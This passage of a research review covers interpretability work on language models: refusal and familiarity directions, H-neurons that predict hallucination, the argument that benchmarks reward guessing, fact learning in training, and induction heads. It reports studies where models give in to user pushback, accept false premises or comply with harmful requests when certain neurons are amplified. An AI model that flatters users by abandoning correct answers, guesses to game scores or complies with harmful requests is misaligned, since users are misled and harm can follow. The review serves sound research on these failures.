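The difference in layers may explain it. Ferrando and colleagues found their best features in the middle layers, before the heads in layers 18 and 20 that carry attributes forward. A change in layer 22 comes too late to affect those heads, and may also come too late to influence whatever turns unfamiliarity into a refusal. The methods also differ. Multiplying a feature has no effect on a prompt where the feature is inactive, while adding its direction always changes the activation.

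Galeone and colleagues also steered with the difference between average activations on fake and real prompts. This made refusals rarer in Gemma 2, but the same type of direction worked as expected in Gemma 4. One possible reason is that Gemma 2 invents answers to most fake prompts, so its average activation on them may include preparation for an invented answer. Gemma 4 declined most questions about unfamiliar athletes, so its average may include preparation for a refusal. If so, a direction built from known and unknown subjects never fully isolates familiarity, and its effect on the output depends on how the model already behaves.

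The paper's main geometric claim is that detection and refusal lie along nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine of 0.12 in this model and 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. The evidence is less direct than it sounds, because the team built both directions from the unembedding matrix, so the cosine compares two sets of opening words. The "detection" direction promotes cautious first words such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The", and the refusal direction promotes words such as "cannot". The cosine also failed to predict behaviour, since Llama 3.2 1B declined every question about a fake entity even though its cosine, the highest of the four, was only 0.20.

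Rotating the first direction by 15 degrees towards the second and adding it raised refusals on new questions from 40% to 73% for obviously fake entities and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones. The model wrongly declined only one of 55 real questions. The rotation may have contributed little, because in a preliminary test on 20 fake entities the unrotated direction produced 17 refusals and the rotated one produced 18. The researchers did not test the unrotated direction on the new questions.

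Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built the missing link into the weights. Their method, CASAL, first asks the model each question ten times. A question counts as known if at least seven answers are right, and as unknown if at least seven are wrong. If $\bar a_k$ and $\bar a_u$ are the average activations in one layer for the two groups, the target for an unknown question with activation $a$ is

$$t_u = a + \alpha(\bar a_u - \bar a_k),$$

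and the target for a known question moves the other way. The researchers then train part of that layer to produce the targets, so that the model needs no steering when it runs.

This reduced hallucination, defined as attempting an unknown question, by about 30% to 40% on several sets of short factual questions. On TriviaQA, a standard set, the model declined 7.9% of known questions before training and 7.3% after, but on PopQA, its accuracy on known questions fell from 91% to 85%. Because the labels describe questions and not names, the method might separate a fact the model knows about Karpathy from one it doesn't. The results also show that a fairly small change to one layer can make a model act more often on information it already has.

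### Declining for lack of knowledge and for safety

Models also decline requests that they could fulfil but that their developers consider harmful. If the two kinds of refusal share circuits, a change that makes a model decline more often when it lacks an answer could also make it more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four prompts. One prompt in each set is unanswerable, for instance because it asks for the phone number of a fictional person. Another has nearly the same wording but asks for something sensitive. The other two are matching prompts, one for each, that the model should answer. For each kind of refusal, subtracting the average activation on the matching prompts from the average on the unanswerable or sensitive prompts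 gives a direction.

The two directions were similar in Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and in versions of these models with extra training on both kinds of refusal. Their cosine similarity peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, in the first half of the network. They separated mainly in the last layers, where the knowledge direction promoted words such as "presently" and the safety direction promoted words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues infer that a model first selects refusal and then specifies the reason.

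A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly, but one trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety cases correctly, where chance is 50%. Adding either direction made the models decline more of the harmless prompts, strongly in Llama and less so in Gemma.

The design probably makes the two kinds of refusal look more alike than they usually are. To match the wording, the researchers drew the unanswerable prompts from the same sensitive topics as the unsafe ones, including personal data and cybersecurity abuse. A request for a fictional person's phone number may well trigger some of the model's caution about privacy. A question about Michael Batkin's sport would be a cleaner case of missing knowledge. The researchers also kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so the results cover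 successful refusals but not cases where a model should decline and doesn't.

### Is declining the default?

Claude 3.5 Haiku's circuit makes it decline unless recognition suppresses the refusal. Not all open models work this way. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to the chat model Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 correctly, answered 402 wrongly and declined 147. All the refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all the questions in that group mention a year. It declined none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, although it got 102 of them wrong. The model seems to decline when it detects a recent date in the question, and otherwise to answer whether or not it has learned the fact.

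The model's activations fit this reading. Kazei searched 32,768 autoencoder features and found one that promotes "As", the usual first word of the model's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff"). It was active on every refusal. He found no comparable feature for invented answers, and suggests that the model produces them by trying to answer as usual when it lacks the fact. But the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the activations, so it could have missed such a feature.

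Steering showed that the direction controls how a response opens but has little effect on the facts available to complete it. For 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, a push towards refusal at the last token of the prompt made 97% of the new responses open with typical refusal words, but only 30% ended as refusals. The rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with such a word, without changing its activations, gave about the same result. A push in the opposite direction turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers but left 93% of correct answers correct.

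Ferrando and colleagues' results suggest that Gemma 2 answers by default, although Kazei groups it with Claude 3.5 Haiku as a model that declines by default. Ferrando and colleagues do not describe it that way. Removing the unknown-entity direction made Gemma decline much less often. If it declined whenever nothing signalled familiarity, removing a signal of unfamiliarity should have had less effect. Gemma also invents answers about places like Norlandia at a high rate, which again suggests that it answers by default.

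Llama is a better candidate. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it did not answer correctly, and 63% of a sample of PopQA questions, compared with 1.7% for Qwen3-1.7B. But a model could have a high refusal rate either because it declines by default or because it answers by default and has a very sensitive detector of unfamiliar subjects. In the related Llama 3.1 8B, removing the unknown-entity direction also reduced refusals, which favours the second explanation for at least some of them. To tell the two apart, researchers could switch off the features for known and unknown entities together and see whether the model still declines.

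Training probably determines whether a model declines by default. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku named a sport for Batkin when the prompt lacked the chat format. According to Kazei, the developers of Llama 3 trained it to decline questions that it had answered confidently but wrongly, while the report on Qwen3 describes nothing similar. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models in Brzezinka's study never declined in 1,600 answers each. Yet their activations distinguished real from invented people and places about as well as those of Gemma 4, which declined often. Brzezinka did not test whether steering could make these three models decline.

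## Neurons that predict hallucination, and how the tendency forms in training

Some models invent answers even though their activations distinguish unfamiliar subjects from familiar ones. One possible reason is a general tendency to give users an answer even when the model has none. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a very small set of neurons indicates this tendency, and that the tendency forms before a model is trained as a chat assistant.

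Gao and colleagues claim that the neurons predict errors, make a model more compliant, and cause factual errors. Each claim needs separate evidence, but they reported tests of only the first two.

### Finding the neurons

A neuron here is one of the key-value memories in an MLP layer, with activation $a_j$ and value vector $v_j$. Gao and colleagues measure its contribution at token $t$ as the length of what it adds to the layer's output, relative to the length of the whole output:

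$$c_{j,t} = \frac{\|a_{j,t}\,v_j\|}{\big\|\sum_k a_{k,t}\,v_k\big\|}.$$

The researchers sampled ten answers from the model to each general-knowledge question in TriviaQA. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it answered wrongly all ten times without ever declining to answer. GPT-4o marked the words that stated the answer, as opposed to filler such as "The answer is". For each response, the researchers averaged every neuron's contribution over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens.

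The researchers trained a logistic regression to separate the answer tokens of false responses from everything else, including the filler in those responses. This discourages the classifier from using neurons that are active throughout a response. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the neurons' contributions, and the same kind of penalty that sparse autoencoders use sets most of the weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-neurons. They made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons in the six models tested, and Gemma-3-4B had about 35 of them.

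For the test, the team sampled one answer per question and used equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing would score 50%. The figures in brackets are for a classifier trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |
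| Mistral-7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |

The H-neurons did better than random neurons in every case but one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the H-neuron classifier did worse than guessing on invented entities. The other models' high scores on this test are less impressive than they look. No answer about an invented medicine can be right, so the faithful responses were presumably refusals or corrections, and a classifier could succeed just by telling these apart from answers. In Mistral-7B, a classifier using random neurons reached 80.9% accuracy on this test.

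The classifier's training data don't show what the neurons respond to. A model that gets a question wrong ten times out of ten often lacks the fact, so the classifier may be detecting unfamiliarity or low confidence rather than a tendency to answer anyway. It could predict hallucinations in either case.

### How general is the signal?

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Their classifiers for Gemma used only four to nine neurons and reached an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.97 on biomedical questions, but 0.63 on a set of questions from web searches.

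However, it seems to matter little which neurons the classifier selects. Of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the classifier left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, this type of penalty tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily. Refitting the classifier on resampled data produced sets that shared, on average, 45% to 69% of their combined members. No neuron appeared in the sets for all three datasets, yet a classifier trained on one dataset always did better than chance on the others. The signal is therefore probably spread over many neurons, of which any one set of H-neurons is a small sample.

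Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found much less transfer. They trained classifiers for five models on six domains, including law, finance and computer code. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.78 within a domain but 0.56 across domains. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature.

Their domains are a poor test of this for factual recall. Only TriviaQA asks for open-ended answers. The other tasks include judging the sentiment of financial phrases and deciding whether code has a vulnerability, where a wrong answer is a misjudgement, not an invented fact. When a task has only two possible answers and the model errs mostly on one of them, a classifier can do well by detecting which answer the model gave. Such a classifier could be systematically wrong on other tasks, which may explain why one trained on code scored 0.21 on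 moral judgements in one model.

Fake citations offer a closer comparison, because one reference contains several facts that can each be wrong. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-32B to produce computer science references from memory and checked each part against a database and web searches. Linear probes on the model's activations detected errors within one kind of information, such as titles or author names, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92, but scored 0.46 to 0.59 when applied to another kind. If the errors shared a single signal for "answering anyway", the probes should have transferred better, although they may also have learned patterns specific to names or dates.

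### Compliance

To test whether the neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 3. They measured how often the model accepted a false premise in a question, such as that cats have feathers, adopted false information supplied in the prompt, abandoned a right answer after a user said "I don't think that's right", and complied with harmful requests.

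Compliance generally rose with $\alpha$ on all four measures. On average, it rose by about 3 percentage points per unit of $\alpha$ in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. The rise was not always steady. As $\alpha$ increased, Gemma-3-4B gave in to pushback more often at first and then less often.

Gao and colleagues interpret hallucination as one form of over-compliance, in which the model satisfies a request at the expense of truth or safety. This would explain why the same neurons affect such different behaviours. The test with false information in the prompt fits this interpretation least well, because the benchmark measures faithfulness to a supplied text and so counts the answer given in the prompt as correct. A model that ignored the text would be hallucinating in the other sense, by departing from its source.

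Their main results also lack a comparison with scaling random neurons. Nguyen's blog post *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons* includes one, in a replication on Gemma-3-4B. According to Nguyen's project log, *Progress*, the model adopted the false information in 64.2% of cases with the H-neurons switched off and in 70.5% at three times their normal activation. Scaling random neurons left the rate at about 66%. This is good evidence that the effect is specific to the selected neurons, but the effect is small, and 86% of the test items gave the same result at every strength.

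Nguyen also found that the neuron with the largest weight dropped out of the classifier when the penalty was loosened, so a large weight doesn't reliably indicate that a neuron is important. For harmful requests, part of the apparent effect came from judging only the beginning of each reply. When full replies were judged, the increase in the model's compliance rate was no longer statistically significant, although its replies became less guarded.

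### Do the neurons cause factual errors?

None of the four compliance tests shows whether H-neurons make a model answer ordinary factual questions wrongly. Gao and colleagues measured TriviaQA performance with the neurons suppressed, but only to help choose the penalty strength, and they do not report the results. Three studies from 2026 tested the claim more directly, with conflicting results.

Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the activations of hallucination-predicting neurons in three models, using 200 questions per domain. Switching the neurons off changed the error rate by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activations changed it by 0.06 points. Neither change was statistically significant. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons are markers of hallucination, but that scaling them is not an effective way to change it.

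Cavus and colleagues switched off nine H-neurons in Gemma, and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. They take this as confirmation of a causal effect, but accuracy should have risen if the neurons caused errors. Switching off random neurons in the same layers also lowered accuracy, to 48.2%, so more than half of the fall was not specific to the H-neurons.

The result does not rule out that suppression reduced false answers, because the scoring rule counts refusals as wrong. If suppression made the model refuse more often, it would give fewer false answers but also lose some lucky guesses, so accuracy could fall. Counting wrong answers and refusals separately would show whether false answers became rarer.

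Chen and colleagues found the best evidence for an effect on factual errors, using neurons selected separately for each part of a citation. Switching off the title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and switching off the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. The same procedure barely changed accuracy for document identifiers and lowered it by 2 points for years and 6 for venues.

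Each condition had only about 100 references, so a gain of 6 points is about six references. Switching off random neurons lowered title accuracy to 59.9%, a surprisingly large drop for at most a few hundred neurons out of 1.77 million. This suggests that small disturbances can change the scores a lot. Multiplying the title neurons' activations by four reduced correct titles to 4.7%, but it also reduced correct author lists to zero, which looks more like general disruption than a specific increase in invented titles.

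### Before chat training

Gao and colleagues tested whether over-compliance comes only from training a model to be helpful. If it does, its neural signs should be absent from the base model, so they applied their classifiers, without retraining, to the base version of each model. They measured AUROC instead of accuracy because chat training shifts the overall size of activations. The classifiers did better than chance for all six models on all three datasets, with an AUROC above 0.86 on TriviaQA for the two Mistral models.

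The researchers also compared each neuron's weights before and after chat training and ranked all neurons from 0 (most changed) to 1 (least changed), so a typical neuron would rank around 0.5. The H-neurons' average rank was about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models. Chat training therefore seems to leave these neurons mostly as they were.

This is good evidence that the signal exists before chat training, but not that the base model already tends to comply, because Gao and colleagues tested compliance only in the chat models. In a base model, the same neurons might reflect uncertainty, which later training could connect to how the model treats users' requests. There is a precedent in entity recognition, where Ferrando and colleagues found features in a base model that affected refusals in the chat version.

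### Why training can favour guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a model trained to match the distribution of text will produce errors even if every sentence in its training data is true. Their explanation of false answers does not refer to neurons or compliance.

Their proof relates generating answers to the simpler task of deciding whether a given answer is valid. Suppose half the answers to be judged are valid and half are random plausible errors. A language model can classify them by accepting any answer whose probability it puts above a threshold. For birthdays, the threshold is 1/364, because each person has 364 possible wrong dates. If the model accepts a false date, it gives that date a probability above 1/364 and so will sometimes generate it. If it rejects the true date, it has put most of its probability elsewhere.

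The resulting bound is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{valid}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta,$$

where $\text{err}$ is the rate at which the model generates errors and $\text{err}_{\text{valid}}$ is the rate at which it misjudges validity. $V_c$ and $E_c$ are the sets of valid and false answers to prompt $c$. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the answers above the threshold and the share those answers have in the training distribution.

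A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the model misjudges 10% of answers and $\delta$ is 0.02, at least 17% of the answers it generates must be wrong.

A model could avoid errors by always answering "I don't know", but $\delta$ would then be large, because that answer is rare in the pretraining text. Ordinary pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, since a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. Kalai and colleagues therefore claim only that base models must make such errors. Later training can teach a model to decline to answer more often than is usual in its pretraining text.

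"Why Language Models Hallucinate" links the error rate on facts that follow no pattern to the share of those facts that appear only once in training. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This reasoning uses a method for estimating unseen cases, in which the share of items seen exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. The model can only guess the birthday of someone it has never encountered.

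The exact theorem subtracts further terms, including $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt N$ for $N$ training examples. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed error rate is only about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. The theorem also assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others, so it fits birthdays much better than facts a model could partly infer, such as a person's native language.

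Later training could remove many of these errors, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, that common evaluations reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with even a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining.

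They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p > t$. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model that is 80% confident should decline.

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, notes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They matter because developers try to improve their models' scores. The theory applies to any model that fits a distribution of text, so it does not predict or require a small set of H-neurons. It also shows that a base model can produce false answers even if it has no tendency to please anyone.

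### When recall and false confidence appear

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed this stage of training directly. They trained small transformers, typically with eight layers and 44 million parameters, on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the models with wordings not seen in training for the person in question, to separate knowledge from memorised sentences.

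The models learned in three phases. They first learned which attributes were common overall, such as which cities were often birthplaces. Performance then stayed level for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The models began to link attributes to individuals only after this plateau.

The team suspected that attention heads were learning to move information from the person's name to the position where the model predicts the attribute. To test this, they saved one model's attention patterns at different points in training and imposed them on a new model while it trained from scratch. The new model had no plateau when it was given patterns saved after the first model's plateau. Patterns from very early in training made learning slower than untrained patterns did, probably because they put more weight on words about the type of attribute than on the person's name.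 This is strong evidence that the attention part of the recall circuit forms during the plateau, at least in this simple setting.

The models made overconfident predictions about people absent from the training data as soon as they began to learn about individuals. False confidence may therefore be a by-product of learning to recall facts, rather than the result of a separate mechanism for answering.

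This overconfidence doesn't necessarily contradict the claim by Kalai and colleagues that base models are well calibrated, because they measure calibration on the training distribution. Zucchet and colleagues drew their biographies from a fixed population, so training never penalised confident guesses about people outside it. Ordinary training text keeps introducing new names, which may limit this kind of overconfidence. The models in the experiment also had no questions to decline, so they show how false confidence can arise but not why a chat model acts on it.

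### Fine-tuning on known and unknown facts

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, can make hallucination worse. It can damage the model's recall of facts it learned earlier, and it can train the model to answer questions whose answers it hasn't learned.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied how fine-tuning damages a model's recall of facts it already knew. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it consistently knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts it had already known. Accuracy on these first reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Larger Qwen and Llama models behaved similarly.

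Updating only the MLP layers did almost as much damage as updating the whole model. Updating only the attention layers kept accuracy on the old facts at 93%, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. Zucchet and colleagues similarly found that training on facts about new people quickly corrupts memories in the MLP layers.

To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues used new facts about invented entities. Some entities had plausible names, such as "Bergadena" for a city, and others had random codes. Adding more facts about plausible names sharply increased forgetting, while even a million facts about codes caused almost none. If the model were running out of capacity, or learning to answer whether or not it had stored the relevant fact, both kinds should have caused similar forgetting. More likely, new facts interfere with stored facts about similar entities.

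This argument applies only to questions the model could answer before fine-tuning. It does not show whether learning unknown facts makes a model more willing to guess about things it never knew.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested a related remedy. They took about 3,500 instruction-following examples and split each response into individual claims. For each claim, another model wrote five questions, and the base model answered each one twice. If the base model could not recall a claim consistently, the researchers removed it from the response. If too little of the response remained, they replaced it with a refusal.

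They then asked fine-tuned versions of Qwen 3 4B for short biographies of 500 people. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model declined 4 requests, and Wikipedia supported 36% of its claims. After training on the filtered responses, it declined 252 requests, and Wikipedia supported 56% of its claims. Much of the improvement came from making fewer claims overall. Unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but supported ones also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561.

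Another experiment held the number of refusals in the training data constant and varied the share of known claims in the other responses. When all of those claims were known, the model declined to write 214 biographies, and the share of supported claims was 52%. It declined 13 when half were known and 4 when none were, and the share of supported claims was about 39% in both cases. The refusals in the training data seem to have had much more effect when the model knew all the facts in the other responses. A plausible explanation is that only then did familiarity reliably indicate whether to answer, so the model could learn to refuse when the facts were unfamiliar.

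The amount of factual detail also varied between these conditions, and the researchers tested only one model. They did not examine H-neurons. Chat training changes the weights of those neurons very little, so it would be useful to know whether this kind of fine-tuning changes their activity or makes the model decline to answer through some other mechanism.

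## In-context learning by matching and copying

To learn a task from the prompt alone, a model must already have some general way of using earlier text. The first circuit that researchers proposed for this finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it as the prediction.

### The induction circuit

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found the circuit in small transformers that have attention layers but no MLP layers. Take the story about Ilse Marwick again. If each name is a single token, the circuit predicts "Marwick" after a later "Ilse" in three steps:

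1. At the first "Marwick", a head in an early layer attends to the token just before it and adds the information "preceded by Ilse" to the residual stream.
2. At the second "Ilse", a head in a later layer attends to positions that carry the information "preceded by Ilse", and so to the first "Marwick". This later head is the induction head.
3. The induction head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to, which is "Marwick".

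The second and third steps use different weights. A head's query and key matrices determine where it attends, while its value and output matrices determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues multiply each pair into a single matrix, giving $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$. Up to a scaling factor, the score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$, where $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$. If the head attends to position $j$, it writes $W_{OV}\,x_j$.

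Let $e_I$ and $e_M$ be the embeddings of "Ilse" and "Marwick". After the early head has run, the vector at the first "Marwick" is $e_M + P e_I$, where $P$ is what that head does to the tokens it copies. The induction head's score from the second "Ilse" is then

$$e_I^\top W_{QK}\,(e_M + P e_I) = e_I^\top W_{QK}\,e_M + e_I^\top W_{QK}P\,e_I.$$

The last term does the matching, because training shapes $W_{QK}P$ to give a high score when the same token appears on both sides. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including a name that never appeared in training. A model with one attention layer has no earlier head to supply this term, so it cannot form the circuit.

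To check that the heads did not rely on ordinary word statistics, the team gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token earlier in the text.

### The induction score

Researchers use much the same test to find induction heads in larger models. In the version that Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) use in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, the model reads $s$ random tokens and then the first $s-1$ of them again. If $A_{m,n}$ is the share of a head's attention that goes from position $m$ to position $n$, its score is

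$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}.$$

With $s = 4$, the sequence might be "lamp, seven, fox, blue, lamp, seven, fox". At the second "lamp", an induction head should attend to the first "seven", in position 2. At the second "seven" it should attend to the first "fox", and at the second "fox" to "blue". If it puts 90%, 80% and 70% of its attention on the right token at these three steps, its score is 0.80. A head that spread its attention evenly over all the tokens up to that point would score about 0.17, and far less on the longer sequences that researchers use.

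This score measures only where a head attends. A head can attend to the right token and still lower that token's probability, as Şahin and colleagues found for two of the ten highest-scoring heads in an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also warns that a high score alone does not show that a head matters for in-context learning.

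### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads, including ones that match approximately, might account for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training. In all but the one-layer models, the gap between the loss on the 50th token and the lower loss on the 500th rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th. Induction heads appeared in the same window, which for large models is the first 1% to 2% of training.

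The predictions that changed were the ones that copying would affect. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the model became much better at completing a repeated "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

To test whether this correlation was causal, the team changed the architecture so that each key could include information from the previous token, which makes the early head unnecessary. One-layer models then also showed the improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier in training. This supports the idea that models improve once they can match on the previous token, though the test was less informative for large models, which can easily form the circuit without the change.

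The best evidence came from ablation experiments in small attention-only models, where nearly all of the token-loss difference depended on the induction heads. But ablating most other heads increased the difference. A larger difference does not always mean a better model, because damage to a model's ordinary predictions can leave more for copying to improve.

In small models with MLP layers, the ablations showed that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only suggested that they account for most of it. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their full-scale models. The evidence there was mainly that the heads appeared at the same time as in-context learning improved, and that some of the heads also did more than literal copying. They acknowledge that something else could have caused both changes, and that the mechanism could change later in training while the token-loss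 difference stays the same.

### Ablation in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and measured few-shot accuracy instead of token-loss difference. They ranked heads by induction score and mean-ablated the top 1% or 3%. For comparison, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

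In one task, the prompt labels four-letter sequences "Foo" if two letters alternate, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if the letters are random. In another, a fruit followed by an animal gets one label, and a piece of furniture followed by a profession gets the other. The labels have no useful meaning, so the model must learn from the examples how to use them. The table gives percentage accuracy with ten examples, where guessing would score about 50%.

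| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% | Top 3% ablated | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, alternating letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| InternLM, alternating letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

Ablating 1% of Llama's heads, about ten, lowered performance by up to 31.6 percentage points. The effect on word pairs was small until the researchers ablated 3%. On ordinary language tasks, they measured how much performance improved with ten examples compared with none. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, the targeted 1% ablation removed 63.8% of Llama's improvement, while ablating random heads removed 11.8%. Hate speech detection was an exception, where the targeted ablation did no more damage than the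 random one.

To test whether the heads matter because they match and copy, Crosbie and Shutova left them in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed an earlier token of the same type as the current one. Blocking 1% of heads this way lowered Llama's accuracy on alternating letters to 65.3%, nearly as far as ablation did. In InternLM, it lowered accuracy slightly more than ablation did.

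This is good evidence that the heads' attention to particular earlier tokens matters, but weaker evidence about how they choose among those tokens. The answer comes after a colon, and each earlier label also follows a colon, so the block stops these heads from attending to either "Foo" or "Bar". A literal match on the colon would find every label equally well. To pick the right one, the model must also represent whether each sequence alternates, and the experiment does not show which components do that.

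The ablation also does not show that induction heads are the main cause of few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, attribute most few-shot learning to function-vector heads.

Even literal copying is hard to attribute to a few heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much better models predict a block of random tokens the second time it appears. Ablating the five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of this gain, depending on the model. In GPT-2 medium it removed just 4.7%, probably because other heads can do the same job.

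*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) found such heads throughout the depth of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models. Ablating them in only the upper or lower half of the layers reduced copying less than ablating the same number of heads across all layers. In models of this size, the "induction circuit" therefore involves many heads doing the same job rather than a single pair.

MLP layers also seem to be involved in copying. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) found heads with induction scores of 0.87 to 0.98 in eight small models, where chance was about 0.01. Ablating the single highest-scoring head damaged copying significantly more than ablating random heads in three of the models, but had little or no significant effect in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP in the same layer often did at least as much damage. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16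 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head.

That comparison is uneven because it sets one head against a layer's entire MLP, and the random ablations covered only heads. Removing an MLP may disrupt prediction in general. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that attention alone produces in-context learning in models that also have MLPs, as it does in the attention-only models where the circuit was first explained.

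### Training text that produces induction heads

If induction heads exploit repetition, repetitive training text should help to produce them. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested this in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. For each training sample $z$, they estimated how giving it more weight would change a head's behaviour:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla f.$$

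Here $L(z)$ is the loss on the sample, $f$ measures how well the head performs induction, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. All three involve only that head's weights, which keeps the calculation manageable.

The most influential samples were full of repeated structure, such as LaTeX and XML files, database entries, and one sample that only repeated "Aczg". Because estimates of influence can be wrong, the researchers also retrained the models. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, made induction heads appear later, and duplicating those samples made them appear earlier. Removing or duplicating random samples had almost no effect.

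No particular batch of text triggers the change, though. Influential samples from earlier or later in training worked about as well as those from the window when the heads appear. Induction scores still rose when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in that window, and models with and without the influential samples eventually reached similar scores. The repetitive text seems to affect how soon induction heads form, but ordinary text contains enough repetition for them to form anyway.

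The token-loss difference rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads. Chen, Luo and Pan call this direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning. They concede that their intervention, which changed the training data, may also have taught other parts of the model to use repetition, and that this could explain the result.

Şahin and colleagues intervened in the opposite direction. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch but ignored its loss on any token that copying could predict, meaning the second token of any pair that had already occurred in the same text. In the story about Ilse Marwick, they would ignore the loss on the second "Marwick". This rule excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss.

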